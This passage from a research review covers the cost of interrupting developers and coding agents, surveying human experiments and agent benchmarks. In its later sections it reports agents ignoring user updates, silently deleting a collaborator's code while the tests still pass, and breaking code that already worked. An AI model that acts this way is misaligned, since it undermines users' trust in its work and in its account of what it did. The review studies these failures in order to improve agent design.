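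This is weak evidence about supervising an agent. Each question was independent of the others, so participants had almost nothing to remember during the wait. Tan and Nov also excluded 165 of their 600 recruits for completing less than 80% of the task, and the wait may have discouraged some of them.

The table lists what an agent's interface could show or do when it calls a developer back, and how well the evidence supports each option. The experiments tested people on other kinds of tasks, so each option would still need to be tested with developers and agents.

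| Feature | Why it should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's last instruction, word for word | They had it in mind when they left | Inference from Altmann and Trafton |
| A prominent mark on the last action and the next one | It shows where to resume | A large arrow at the last action helped and a small mark did not, in experiments that Trafton and Monk review; the participants had taken that action themselves |
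| A list of what changed since the developer last looked | They can't remember what they didn't see | Inference from the way agents work |
| A place to note the next step of their own work before opening the prompt | It gives them time to prepare | Preparation sped up resumption at first, but the benefit faded with practice, as Trafton and colleagues found |
| Their own work, visible next to the prompt | It keeps cues in view | Observations of window use that Salvucci and colleagues cite; the cause is uncertain |
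| Time elapsed or remaining | It makes the wait more predictable | It changed how the wait felt but not later performance, according to Tan and Nov |

Reminders are harder to design when a developer supervises several agents. If every run sends the same notification, "Agent needs your approval", the developer comes to associate it with all of them, so it is a poor cue for any one. A distinct name, color or position for each run should work better. Trafton and Monk describe an experiment in which a blue dot that stood for a single task kept people from forgetting that task after an interruption. With a dozen runs, though, the developer would first have to learn which run each mark stands for.

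The number of agents may also matter less than how often the developer has to switch between them. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues cite a study by Vasilescu and colleagues in which developers who worked on several projects produced more than those who did not, but frequent switching within a day was associated with lower productivity. More productive developers may take on more projects, so the study doesn't show that adding projects, or agents, would raise anyone's output. If the pattern holds for agents, a developer could work better with five agents that each need one long review a day than with two that ask something every few minutes.

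## Is it cheaper to interrupt people between subtasks?

When an agent needs an answer, the harness can often choose when to show the question. Experiments since 2004 suggest that people resume work faster and mind the interruption less if it comes at the right boundary between two subtasks. But some boundaries are no better than a random moment, and in the laboratory the right ones saved people only a few seconds per interruption.

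### Where a task has boundaries

Suppose the developer is reviewing a colleague's change to three files. The review divides into files, each file into functions, and each function into small steps, such as recalling what the calling code expects and typing a comment about it. The developer has little to remember if a prompt arrives between two files, but has to keep the whole comment in mind if it arrives between recalling and typing.

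In 1986 Miyata and Norman proposed that mental workload falls between subtasks, because a person has finished using attention and memory for one subtask and has not yet committed them to the next. *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks* (Bailey and Iqbal, 2008) tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. Twenty-four people planned routes, edited a document or sorted email while an eye tracker recorded their pupil size 250 times a second.

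Bailey and Iqbal drew each task as a tree of subtasks and gave every boundary a level. The level is one plus the depth of the smallest task or subtask that contains the steps on either side of the boundary. The whole task has depth 0, so a level 1 boundary separates its largest parts. A level 4 boundary separates tiny steps, such as finding a road on the map and memorizing its length.

In route planning, pupils were about 12% wider than at rest during the mental steps, and they did not narrow measurably across all the boundaries together. When Bailey and Iqbal left out level 4, pupils narrowed by 0.8 percentage points on average, and the drop at level 1 was 4.3 points larger than at level 4. *Towards an Index of Opportunity* (Iqbal, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2005), an earlier analysis of part of the data, found a small drop even across all boundaries. But it compared the lowest reading within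 each boundary with the reading just before it, which makes a drop more likely to appear than comparing averages, as the 2008 analysis did.

The tree is only a rough guide to workload. In document editing, workload was lowest at a level 2 boundary, between the second and third edits. Bailey and Iqbal also acknowledge that no known technique can check whether a tree groups the steps correctly, and merging two of its layers would change the level of every boundary below them. The boundaries were also brief, lasting about half a second on average and about a second at level 1 in the two longer tasks, so a prompt that arrives slightly late lands in the next subtask.

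### Good and bad moments

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, directly compared interruptions at different moments in a task. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where each step ended. Then 16 students edited documents, summarized short videos and searched the web for publications. In three trials out of four, a news story filled the screen and the student had to choose a title for it. The "best" moments came after a step whose end most observers had marked, such as finishing an edit, and the "worst" came in the middle of an action, such as typing an edit.

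Students rated their annoyance 56% higher after the worst moments than after the best, and 43% higher after random moments than after the best. For frustration, the increases were 49% and 20%. The comparison between random and best moments matters more here, because a harness that doesn't track what the developer is doing interrupts more or less at random. Only the students' sense of time pressure differed reliably between those two. In the video task, the worst moments were also bad because the news story covered the picture while the narration went on, which has little to do with workload.

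Adamczyk and Bailey found no effect on resumption lag, but their software recorded events only to the nearest second. Iqbal and Bailey measured the lag more finely in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (2005). They again used a news story to interrupt 12 people, at random moments and at the boundaries where the pupil study had found the lowest and highest workload.

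| Measure | Best | Worst | Random | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resumption lag | 2.06 s | 6.69 s | 5.66 s | – |
| Annoyance | 1.69 | 2.07 | 2.35 | 1.26 |
| How far the system respected their task | 3.02 | 1.85 | 2.17 | 4.02 |

The lag was reliably shorter after interruptions at the best moments than after either of the other two kinds. The differences in annoyance between the three kinds narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but with 12 people this is weak evidence either way.

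The worst moments in this experiment were also boundaries, such as the gap between recalling a number and typing it. People resumed no faster after interruptions at these moments than after interruptions at random ones, so a harness that waits for the next pause between two actions might gain nothing. The resumption lags also include the ordinary pause between two actions, which Bailey and Iqbal found to be longer at major boundaries than at minor ones. Subtracting that pause would probably make the best moments look even better.

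*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) summarizes larger effects from Bailey and Konstan (2006). People interrupted by notifications in the middle of a task took up to 27% longer to complete it, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as anxious. These are the largest effects, and the typical ones may be much smaller. Two other papers from the same group give the 27% figure as "up to 30%", and one of them applies it to the time to resume a task rather than complete it.

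Most of these experiments come from one group at the University of Illinois. As support from elsewhere, Iqbal and Bailey cite a 2002 experiment by Monk, Boehm-Davis and Trafton in which people resumed faster when interrupted just before a subtask than during one.

### Predicting the cost from the task

Measuring everyone's pupils is impractical, so Iqbal and Bailey tried to predict the lag from the task's structure alone (*Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, 2006). Twelve people edited short videos, planned routes and edited documents. Each did five rounds of each task, with two interruptions per round, always at a boundary. In each interruption, they decided whether to buy or sell some shares, which took about 20 seconds. This produced 360 lags, 337 of them usable.

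The lags varied so much that Iqbal and Bailey worked with their natural logarithms, which averaged 7.3. The unit must be milliseconds, because elsewhere they convert 7.44 to 1,702 milliseconds. The typical lag was therefore e^7.3 milliseconds, or about 1.5 seconds. This is a geometric mean, so a few long lags raise it less than they would raise an ordinary average. The reported spread implies that roughly two thirds of the lags were between half a second and four seconds. The longest was 19 seconds, and the shortest was 0.06 seconds, which is too short for anyone to have considered what to do next.

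Of the seven features they tried, three predicted the lag best:

ln(lag in milliseconds) = 6.197 + 0.38 × level + 0.158 × carryover + 0.077 × difficulty

Carryover is how much a person must keep in mind across the boundary, from 0 for nothing to 3 for something like a seven-digit number. Difficulty describes the next subtask, from 1 for moving the mouse to 6 for mental arithmetic. Between finishing a video and saving it, the level is 1, the carryover 0 and the difficulty 1, so the formula gives a lag of 0.8 seconds. Between memorizing a seven-digit number and recalling it to type, the level is 3, the carryover 3 and the difficulty 4, so the lag is 3.4 seconds. Each level further down the tree makes the lag about 46% longer.

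The formula explains 26% of the variation in the lags. That figure may be too high, because the analysis appears to treat the 337 lags as independent although they came from only 12 people. The presence of an obvious visual cue was one of the features that dropped out of the formula. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which a large red arrow helped people resume, since Iqbal and Bailey recorded only whether there was a cue, not how noticeable it was.

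Because single predictions were so uncertain, the researchers trained a small neural network to sort boundaries by lag into short, medium and long, using the same three features. The typical lags in these classes were 0.4, 1.4 and 5.6 seconds. The network was right 63% of the time on the original tasks when cross-validated, meaning tested on data held out from training. Answering "medium" every time would have been right 53% of the time.

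Iqbal and Bailey tested the network on 12 new people doing two new tasks, making a collage in Photoshop and designing an electronic form. It classified 53% of 134 lags correctly, which they compare with 33% for random guessing. Always answering "cheap" would have been right 47% of the time, although nobody could have known beforehand that it would be the most common class. Always answering "medium", the most common class in the first experiment, would have been right 35% of the time.

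Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure for a harness, which mainly needs to find good moments to interrupt. Of the 42 lags at boundaries where the network had predicted short lags, 35 were short. It was much worse at identifying long lags, getting only 13 of 44 right. But the 42 lags came from just four boundaries, two in each task, so another pair of tasks could easily give a different result.

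The time saved per interruption was small. The typical lag was 0.5 seconds at the boundaries labeled "cheap" and 1.7 seconds at those labeled "expensive". A developer who answers 50 prompts a day would save about a minute if all of them came at boundaries with the shorter lag instead of the longer one. Based on the averages from the 2005 experiment, moving them from random moments to the best ones would save three minutes.

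These calculations could understate the benefit for programmers, who often need more than a minute to get back into interrupted work. If good timing shortened their recovery in the same proportion as it shortened the lags in the 2005 study, a five-minute recovery would take less than two minutes. But much of a programmer's recovery may be rereading code and checking what has changed, which would take just as long however well the interruption was timed. The laboratory tasks lasted about five minutes and followed a set order, so we can't tell from them which possibility is closer to the truth.

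### Detecting the boundaries automatically

In the experiments so far, a researcher watched the participant's screen from another computer and sent each interruption by hand. To use the formula for how disruptive an interruption is, someone also has to draw the tree in advance. This is feasible for a fixed checklist but hardly for programming, where the next step depends on the result of the last one.

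Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Understanding and developing models for detecting and differentiating breakpoints during interactive tasks*, tried to find the boundaries without knowing the task. They recorded people at work on their computers and had observers mark each breakpoint, or boundary between two units of activity, along with its size. Statistical models then learned which patterns of activity went with each size. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey give examples from programming:

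| Breakpoint | Example |
|---|---|
| Coarse | Leaving the code to use a media player |
| Medium | Moving from one source file to another in the same project |
| Fine | Moving from editing code to compiling and debugging it |

Oasis is a system that uses such models to time notifications. A program that needs to notify the user specifies a breakpoint size, and Oasis monitors the user's activity and signals when a breakpoint of that size occurs. Oasis needs a plug-in for each application to recognize fine and medium breakpoints, and Iqbal and Bailey wrote one for the programming environment Visual Studio.

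*Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) describes two studies of automatic scheduling, which Iqbal and Bailey published again in 2008. The models detected breakpoints in new work reasonably well but did not reliably distinguish larger breakpoints from smaller ones. This is a serious weakness, since workload drops most at the larger ones. Holding notifications until a breakpoint still made people less frustrated and quicker to react than delivering them immediately. The best size of breakpoint depended on how relevant the notification was.

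Züger and Fritz (2015) instead looked for physical signs that a developer could be interrupted. *Toward a Better Understanding of How to Develop Software Under Stress* (2018) describes the sensors used in this line of research, which recorded pupil size, blinks, brain activity, the skin's electrical activity and heart activity. A simple statistical classifier then used the data to distinguish levels of a developer's mental state. Another model of this kind, listed in *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018), relied on people's own ratings of their workload and interruptibility. A model trained on such ratings predicts when people feel interruptible, which may not be when they would resume work fastest.

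Activity in the editor is much easier to record. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) presents a system that withholds AI suggestions while a developer is typing rapidly, making frequent corrections or facing many errors. This may work less well for someone supervising agents. A developer reading an agent's changes types very little, so with a detector trained on typing and compiling, careful reading could be hard to tell from a break.

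### Unrequested suggestions while programming

Two recent studies tested the timing of help that AI assistants offer programmers without being asked. This help is more like an agent's questions than news stories and share prices are, because it concerns the code the person is writing.

For *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) built an assistant called Codellaborator. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs. For one program they used a version that only responded to requests, and for the other two they used versions that also offered help unprompted. Six kinds of event could trigger an offer, including running the program, pasting several lines and not touching the keyboard or mouse for 30 seconds. Of 398 offers, the students took up 53%, ignored or missed 35% and found 12% disruptive.

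Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers who worked on their own projects for five days. A feature in their code editor, JetBrains's Fleet, made 229 offers to improve the quality of their code. Each offer came after the developer made a commit, gave the AI an ambiguous instruction, or declined an edit that the AI had proposed.

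| Study | What triggered the offer | Share taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | An edit of several lines, such as a paste | 73% |
| Pu and colleagues | A comment written in the code | 69% |
| Pu and colleagues | Running the program | 67% |
| Kuo and colleagues | A commit | 52% |
| Kuo and colleagues | An ambiguous instruction to the AI | 46% |
| Kuo and colleagues | A declined AI edit | 31% |

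Kuo and colleagues counted any offer that a developer chose to view, while Pu and colleagues looked for a response such as using the suggested code, so the shares can't be compared between the studies. Within each study, both teams conclude that boundaries work best. Kuo and colleagues report that developers dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one developer compared them to advertising.

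The numbers only partly support this conclusion. Pu and colleagues don't count a comment in the code as a boundary, yet students took up offers triggered by comments about as often as offers made when they ran the program. Completing a block of code is a boundary, but students ignored about half of the offers it triggered. Many of these offers only acknowledged the finished code and asked whether the student needed anything else, so students probably ignored them as much for their content as for their timing.

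The JetBrains study has the same problem. The assistant offered to review finished work after a commit, but after a declined edit it offered more help to someone who had just turned its help down. Declining an edit could also count as a small boundary, since it closes one exchange with the AI. A fairer test would offer the same suggestion at randomly chosen moments. The difference between commits (52%) and ambiguous instructions (46%) could easily be due to chance, since there were only 35 offers for ambiguous instructions.

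The idle trigger was the clearest failure in Pu and colleagues' study. They had assumed that 30 seconds without activity meant low workload, but students said they were usually thinking through a design or a problem at those times. Decades earlier, as Iqbal and colleagues point out, Miyata and Norman had argued that inactivity is generally a bad time to interrupt because people often use it to plan or evaluate. A harness that waits for the developer to stop typing could therefore interrupt at some of the worst moments.

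The stage of the work also mattered. Debugging accounted for 26% of the interactions in Pu and colleagues' study but only 7% of the disruptions. Writing planned code accounted for the most disruptions (33%), but also for 38% of the interactions, so its disruption rate was no higher than average. Students who had just run a failing program were often looking for help, and offering it then interrupted very little.

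Both studies measured how long people took to deal with the assistant's response, not how long they took to return to what they had been doing. People dealt with the response faster when the assistant had started the exchange. The students took about 19 seconds instead of 35, and the professionals took about 45 instead of 101. People may save their harder problems for the exchanges they start, which would produce the same difference. The students finished their programs no faster with unprompted help.

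Even with this attention to timing, students found the offers disruptive. On a seven-point scale of disruption, they rated the version that waited for requests 1.6 and the other two 3.8 and 4.6. The version rated 3.8 showed where in the file the assistant was working, but the difference between those two ratings was not statistically significant. At JetBrains, engagement rates stayed steady over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. The developers who stopped may have included some who were annoyed by the offers.

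### The price of waiting

Interrupting at a good moment means someone has to wait for it. In the 2005 experiment, the best moments were on average only a few seconds away from the others, so a short delay gave most of the benefit. But the next commit may be an hour away, and an agent that sits idle for that hour so the developer can resume a few seconds faster loses far more time than it saves. Waiting makes more sense if the agent has other work to do in the meantime, or if the interruption would have set the developer back by minutes.

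The best time to interrupt also depends on relevance, because people return to their work faster after an interruption that relates to it. If the developer is reading the date functions and the agent has a question about them, it is easiest to answer while that code is fresh in their mind. By the next coarse breakpoint, they would have moved on. For a question about another project, the end of the review would probably be a better time. The experiments with news stories and share prices are a better guide to unrelated questions like this one than to questions about the code being read.

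People in those experiments also had to respond at once to a window that covered their work. An approval prompt usually waits, so automatic timing may help less than the laboratory figures suggest, unless the notification alone breaks the developer's concentration or the developer habitually clicks on it straight away.

For urgent messages, Adamczyk and Bailey suggest giving each notification a time limit and looking for the best moment within it. A request to start the UTC migration could wait until the developer reaches the end of a function. But if the migration is already changing invoices, every second of delay may mean more records to repair. The developer should then hear about it immediately, even in the middle of a sentence.

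## What does an interruption cost the agent?

A pause alone has almost no effect on a coding agent, because the model's input is the same however long the pause lasts. Interrupted people tend to forget what they were doing, but the agent's problem is nearly the reverse. When a new instruction arrives, the old one is still in the context, word for word, along with all the conclusions based on it.

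### Four costs in the UTC job

By the time the developer writes that invoices must stay in local time, the agent has already rewritten the shared date functions to return UTC and planned the migration around them. The correction is one line at the end of a long context, much of which is based on using UTC. To follow it properly, the agent has to find every earlier decision that affects invoices. If it changes only the migration script, the invoice code will still call functions that return UTC.

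A hard stop can also leave work half done. Suppose the shop is in Berlin and the developer presses Esc when the migration has converted six of ten tables. An order placed at 00:30 on March 1 now reads 23:30 on February 28 in the converted tables and still reads 00:30 on March 1 in the others. If the agent reruns the script from the start, it moves the timestamps in the first six tables back by another hour. A migration that either converts every table or changes none avoids this.

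Half-finished edits to files are easier to spot, because the developer can compare the files with the last commit. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) presents a system that aborts runs that seem bound to fail. It notes that an abort often comes in the middle of a repair or just before an edit, so the system completes the intended series of edits before saving them for reuse.

Interruptions also use extra tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, because the agent may reread files, revise its plan or redo work. Some of the earlier computation remains usable, though. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a user who changes the plan while the model is still processing the repository. The server should drop the work on the old plan but keep the stored results of processing the code, which both plans need. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which offers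 practical advice rather than experimental results, says that queued messages add little overhead, while a hard stop wastes tokens and makes the agent work things out again. It also suggests telling the agent that it need not restart, because an ambiguous message can lead it to throw away finished work.

Finally, the agent can lose its context, for instance when the process crashes or the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary. The edited files survive, but the reasons for the edits may be lost. A summary of the UTC job might keep "converted the date functions" and drop "except for invoices". *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes a recovery procedure for Codex runs that lasted many hours. After a crash, or 30 minutes without activity, a supervising program starts a new conversation and asks the agent to work out the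 situation from the files. This should work better if the agent has been recording its decisions in a file.

### Interrupting a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone interrupts that chain. They measured the length of each model's reasoning on a problem it solved undisturbed, then cut the same reasoning off at points from 10% to 90% of its length and inserted an interruption. The problems were math questions, from school level up to the difficult AIME competition, and programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench.

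Some interruptions were hard stops, which forced the model to answer at once. Accuracy was generally higher when the stop came later, so the partial reasoning was useful. But on hard problems, models stopped early often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, they reasoned in code comments. Wu and colleagues call this leakage. A user who stops a model to get a quick answer may therefore save much less time than expected.

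Asking the model to hurry did little harm on easy problems. On hard ones, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%. When the request came 90% of the way through, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens on the request itself.

Updated specifications hurt performance the most. In one programming problem, a jury awards scores from 0 to y, and the update changes the range to 1 to y. The models needed each update to answer correctly, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. With updates at the 30% mark, roughly 80% of the resulting errors involved what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questioned the update and kept reasoning from the original problem. This happened even though the system prompt had told the models to expect updates.

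The researchers added a few sentences after the update, written as if the model were speaking, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This removed the problem on the two easier sets of math problems and reduced it on AIME and LiveCodeBench, although Qwen3 remained fragile on programming. A paraphrase worked about as well, so the exact wording probably matters little.

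These results may not carry over to coding agents. The experiments tested reasoning within a single answer, with no files to change and no tools to call. They mostly used open-weight models because companies with closed models don't let outsiders intervene in the reasoning. The main results come from fairly small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Size seems to matter at the low end, since a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters handled updates much worse than those with 8 and 32 billion.

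Wu and colleagues also inserted the interruption into the model's own reasoning, whereas a coding agent normally gets a user message between actions. When they tried user messages instead, guided updates were slightly less effective but still worked better than unguided ones. The self-doubt result is the most relevant to the invoice example, because the agent has to accept a correction that contradicts the original request. A user could make clear that the correction takes priority by writing "This replaces what I said earlier about invoices", though the experiment didn't test such a message from a user.

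### Changing the task during a run

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied agents that take actions on websites. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on realistic copies of five sites, including a shop, a map and a code-hosting service. For each task, a model wrote a faulty first request and a later message that corrected it by adding a missing detail, revising a wrong one or retracting an unnecessary one. The researchers ran the agent on the faulty request alone, then replayed the first 60% of that run, delivered the message and let the agent continue.

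The models did most of their adapting within about ten actions. Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks ten actions after an addition and 55% after thirty. The table compares the models' results with additions to their results in runs without the message.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with it | Change in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | +8% |
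| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | +22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | +44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% | +20% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | +13% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | +3% |

The number of actions hardly changed, so the overhead was mostly extra thinking. Much of it was wasted. With the message, Haiku wrote about 2,600 more tokens on tasks it failed either way, and slightly fewer on tasks it completed either way.

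These figures show that agents use late information, but not how much better they would have done with it from the start. The comparison is with uninterrupted agents that were working on a faulty request. When the message was a revision or retraction, the Claude models took two to eight fewer actions on average than without it, probably because they didn't have to search for something that didn't exist or that the user didn't want. Measuring the effect of the delay would also require runs in which the agent got the complete request at the start.

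One of their examples shows how an agent can acknowledge an update without carrying it out. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user changed the starting point to Randyland, another place in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's "From" field, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. A coding agent makes the same kind of mistake if it agrees that invoices are an exception and then runs a migration script it wrote before the correction.

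In the appendix, Zou and colleagues test messages sent at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the run, and conclude that large models do better with later interruptions and small ones do worse. Opus improved from 47% to 57%, but Sonnet fell from 47% to 42%. The evidence on small models is unreliable because the table seems to contain copying errors. Haiku's results at the three later positions are identical to DeepSeek's on every website, and its 28% at the 60% position conflicts with the 38% in the main experiment. Mistral's results at 80% are identical to Qwen's. The only other evidence on small models is a drop of six points for DeepSeek and four for Qwen between the earliest and latest positions, which could easily be chance in 165 tasks.

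### Requirements that arrive turn by turn

Two benchmarks from June 2026 test coding agents on instructions spread over several turns. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 programming tasks to compare agents given the full specification at the start with agents given a vague request and then further requirements from a simulated user who inspects their work. InterruptBench does not include this comparison.

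GPT-5.5 solved 48% of the tasks when given the full specification and 25% when the requirements came gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 51% to 27%. With gradual requirements, GPT-5.5 also took 425 steps per task instead of 109, and the cost rose from $2.78 to $9.84.

In an audit of 287 failed runs, forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up roughly a third of the failure labels. A requirement from an earlier turn normally stays in the context, but that is evidently not enough for an agent to act on it 200 steps later.

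The drop from about 50% to 26% still overstates how much late instructions hurt performance. About 12% of the labels marked requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a flaw in the benchmark. The first request was also deliberately vague, so agents had to guess what to build. With a simpler simulated user and about half as many exchanges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both solved 29% of tasks, compared with 25% and 23% with the more demanding user in the same test. Sending requirements in fewer, fuller messages may help, but the differences were only three to five tasks out of 75.

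*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions with real users. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. The simulated user says nothing by default and considers speaking only after the agent completes a turn. These results therefore apply to a developer who waits for the agent to stop before asking for more, not to one who interrupts mid-turn. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) found that changing requirements led agents to break working code more often, but it tested only 11 tasks.

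### When the user edits the code

Instead of sending a message, the developer might fix the invoice code by hand while the agent works elsewhere. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found user edits in 59% of the sessions in the SWE-chat dataset. To test how agents respond to such edits, they used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports from Python projects with tests that check the fix. Up to three times per run, when the agent reached the relevant code, the researchers changed a few lines there and sent a message attributing the change to the user. The changes looked plausible but conflicted with the fix.

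The nine models solved 7.7 percentage points fewer tasks on average. The loss ranged from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder. The control conditions help to separate the cost of the interruption from the cost of its content:

| What the agent encountered | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Messages without any edit (four models) | Between −2 and +3 points |
| A harmless edit (seven models) | −0.1 points on average |
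| A conflicting edit (the same seven models) | −7.2 points on average |

Messages arriving or code changing while the agents worked hardly affected them. They failed tasks when the change conflicted with the goal and they didn't resolve the conflict. Announcing the edit didn't reliably help. Of the four models tested both ways, three did slightly worse when a message accompanied the edit than when the edit came without one.

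In 63.3% of the audited failures, the agent left the conflicting edit in place. That counts as a mistake because Tan and colleagues made every edit wrong on purpose, so the experiment mostly measures whether agents catch a user's mistakes. A developer who edits the invoice code by hand usually wants the agent to keep the edit, and an agent that defers to the user would then do well.

An agent can also make the opposite error and delete a change it should have kept. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was fixing a problem in Django, a web framework, when a collaborator added a function for controlling migrations. The agent used the function at first but later removed it. All 39 original tests still passed, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have missed the removal.

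Their benchmark is the closest yet to a controlled test of changes during a coding run. It saves the agent's files and conversation partway through a run, then continues from there twice, once without a change and once with it. It tests 17 systems, including recent ones, on 120 scenarios, at nine points in the run for each scenario. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 62% to 18%.

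The changed version was also harder to pass because agents had to preserve other people's work and, in some cases, check the current state again before finishing. In one case the final code passed the original tests, but the agent failed partly because it hadn't consulted an information source again after its edits. The fall from 67% to 25% therefore reflects both the change and the extra requirements. In two of the twelve kinds of change, no system ever succeeded in both continuations, which may be due as much to the checks as to the agents.

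The scenarios most like the forgotten invoices are those where a hidden constraint is revealed during the run. Thirteen of the 17 systems never succeeded both with and without the new constraint. Fable 5.1 succeeded in both cases 16% of the time, and Astra 15%. Agents also struggled with effects outside the repository. In one scenario, a cancellation arrived after such an effect had happened. The agent compensated for the effect but failed the check on its workspace files. An agent that restores the shop's database could likewise leave the code in the wrong state.

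Huang and colleagues then gave five of the systems a notice of the change, added a way to read the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised success in both continuations by six to nine points. In four of the five systems, removing the old conversation contributed the most. Raising the token budget beyond four million added almost nothing. Because the researchers always added the steps in the same order, we don't know how well removing the old conversation would work alone. But the result fits the idea that old context hurts an agent's performance more than forgetting does.

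The effect of timing contradicts the result for Opus on InterruptBench. Astra did 20 points worse when the change came at the last three positions than at the first three, and Fable 5.1 did 15 points worse, while a few weaker systems did slightly better. This is possibly because the positions count actions. After the same number of actions, a fast agent may be almost finished while a slow one has barely started, so more of the fast agent's work depends on how things were before the change.

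### Does an agent's run have breakpoints?

People resume more easily after an interruption between subtasks because they have less to keep in mind then. A model reads its whole context at every step, so there is no obvious reason its load would drop between subtasks. If there are good moments to interrupt an agent, they probably depend on the state of the files and on how much work is based on the instruction that is about to change. The table compares five possible moments.

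| Moment | Why it might be good | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Between two tool calls | No action is running | Zou and colleagues interrupted only between actions, so they had no comparison with the middle of one |
| After planning, before the first edit | There is no code to undo | Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, compared it with earlier and later points |
| After the tests pass | The code probably works | Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured what happens when agents continue, but didn't interrupt them |
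| At a commit | There is a saved state to return to | Apparently untested |
| At the end of a turn | The agent has stopped | SWE-INTERACT and SWE-Together use it, without comparing it with other moments |

Patel and colleagues come closest to testing a breakpoint directly. In their recorded runs, the agent typically made its first edit to the source code 60% of the way through, after reading files and reproducing the bug. They took failed runs, restored them to a chosen point and added a repair plan written by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent then continued with the same number of further steps in each condition. On 161 tasks that they could compare at all four points, the results were:

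| Point of interruption | Failed tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the actions | 43 (27%) |
| At the last recorded reasoning step before the first edit | 56 (35%) |
| Immediately before the first edit | 50 (31%) |
| After 90% of the actions | 50 (31%) |

Patel and colleagues take this as support for intervening before the first edit, since no other point did better, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The second and third points are practically the same boundary, and the third did no better than an interruption near the end of the run. In a smaller comparison of 29 runs, a plan before the first edit and one before a later edit each recovered 15 of the runs.

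The early point had the weakest result, and Patel and colleagues suggest that the planner had seen too little of the investigation to write a good plan. If so, later points worked better because the planner knew more, not because the agent was easier to interrupt then. A developer who already knows that invoices are an exception has no reason to wait for the agent to read more code.

The moment the tests pass seems like a natural time to stop an agent. Cim and colleagues saved every version of the code an agent produced and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each one. In their main experiments, 35% to 60% of the steps in a typical successful run came after the first correct version, and the agents spent most of those steps checking their work. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent then broke the code and finished with a version that failed.

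A perfectly timed stop would have saved those runs and many steps. But neither the agent nor the developer can see the hidden tests, and the visible ones may pass while the code is still wrong. An agent can also break correct code temporarily and then repair it, which happened in 3% to 31% of the runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. A developer who stops the agent at an arbitrary moment after the tests first pass could therefore stop it while the code is broken. Stopping after the latest version has passed, before the agent edits it again, would be safer.

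For now, the strongest case for interrupting an agent at a breakpoint rests on practical consequences rather than evidence about the model. For example, if an agent is about to migrate customer records, a correction before the migration starts only requires changing a script, while the same correction after it has started requires repairing the records.

### Continue, roll back or restart?

After an interruption, the developer can let the agent continue with its conversation and files, return to an earlier point, or start again with a fuller instruction. Continuing usually takes fewer tokens in total than restarting, as Wu and colleagues found when they gave models an update with the added guidance. On programming problems, one model, GPT-OSS, never used more than 110% of its normal reasoning. Restarting 90% of the way through would have brought the total to about 190%.

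Patel and colleagues made a similar comparison with coding agents, using 223 failed runs. Some agents resumed each run from just before its first edit, while others started the task again, and both groups got the same repair plans. Resuming recovered 79 tasks and restarting recovered 81, but the restarted agents made twice as many calls to the model. In the full set of 500 tasks, resuming used 33% fewer tokens. Most of the recoveries depended on the plan, since agents that resumed without one recovered only nine tasks. Stopping and resuming an agent is therefore unlikely to help if the developer has nothing new to tell it.

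Restarting can also discard a run that was going well. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that restarting every run at step 10 would lower the chance of success by seven percentage points on the tasks studied. Some of those runs would have succeeded without a restart, and the new attempts had fewer steps remaining.

Some options fall between continuing and restarting. The system in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* starts a new conversation but gives the agent access to the edits from the aborted run, which it can adopt or ignore. This is meant to save the agent from rediscovering what it had already found, without drawing it back into the old line of reasoning. The paper reports that this works better than restarting with nothing.

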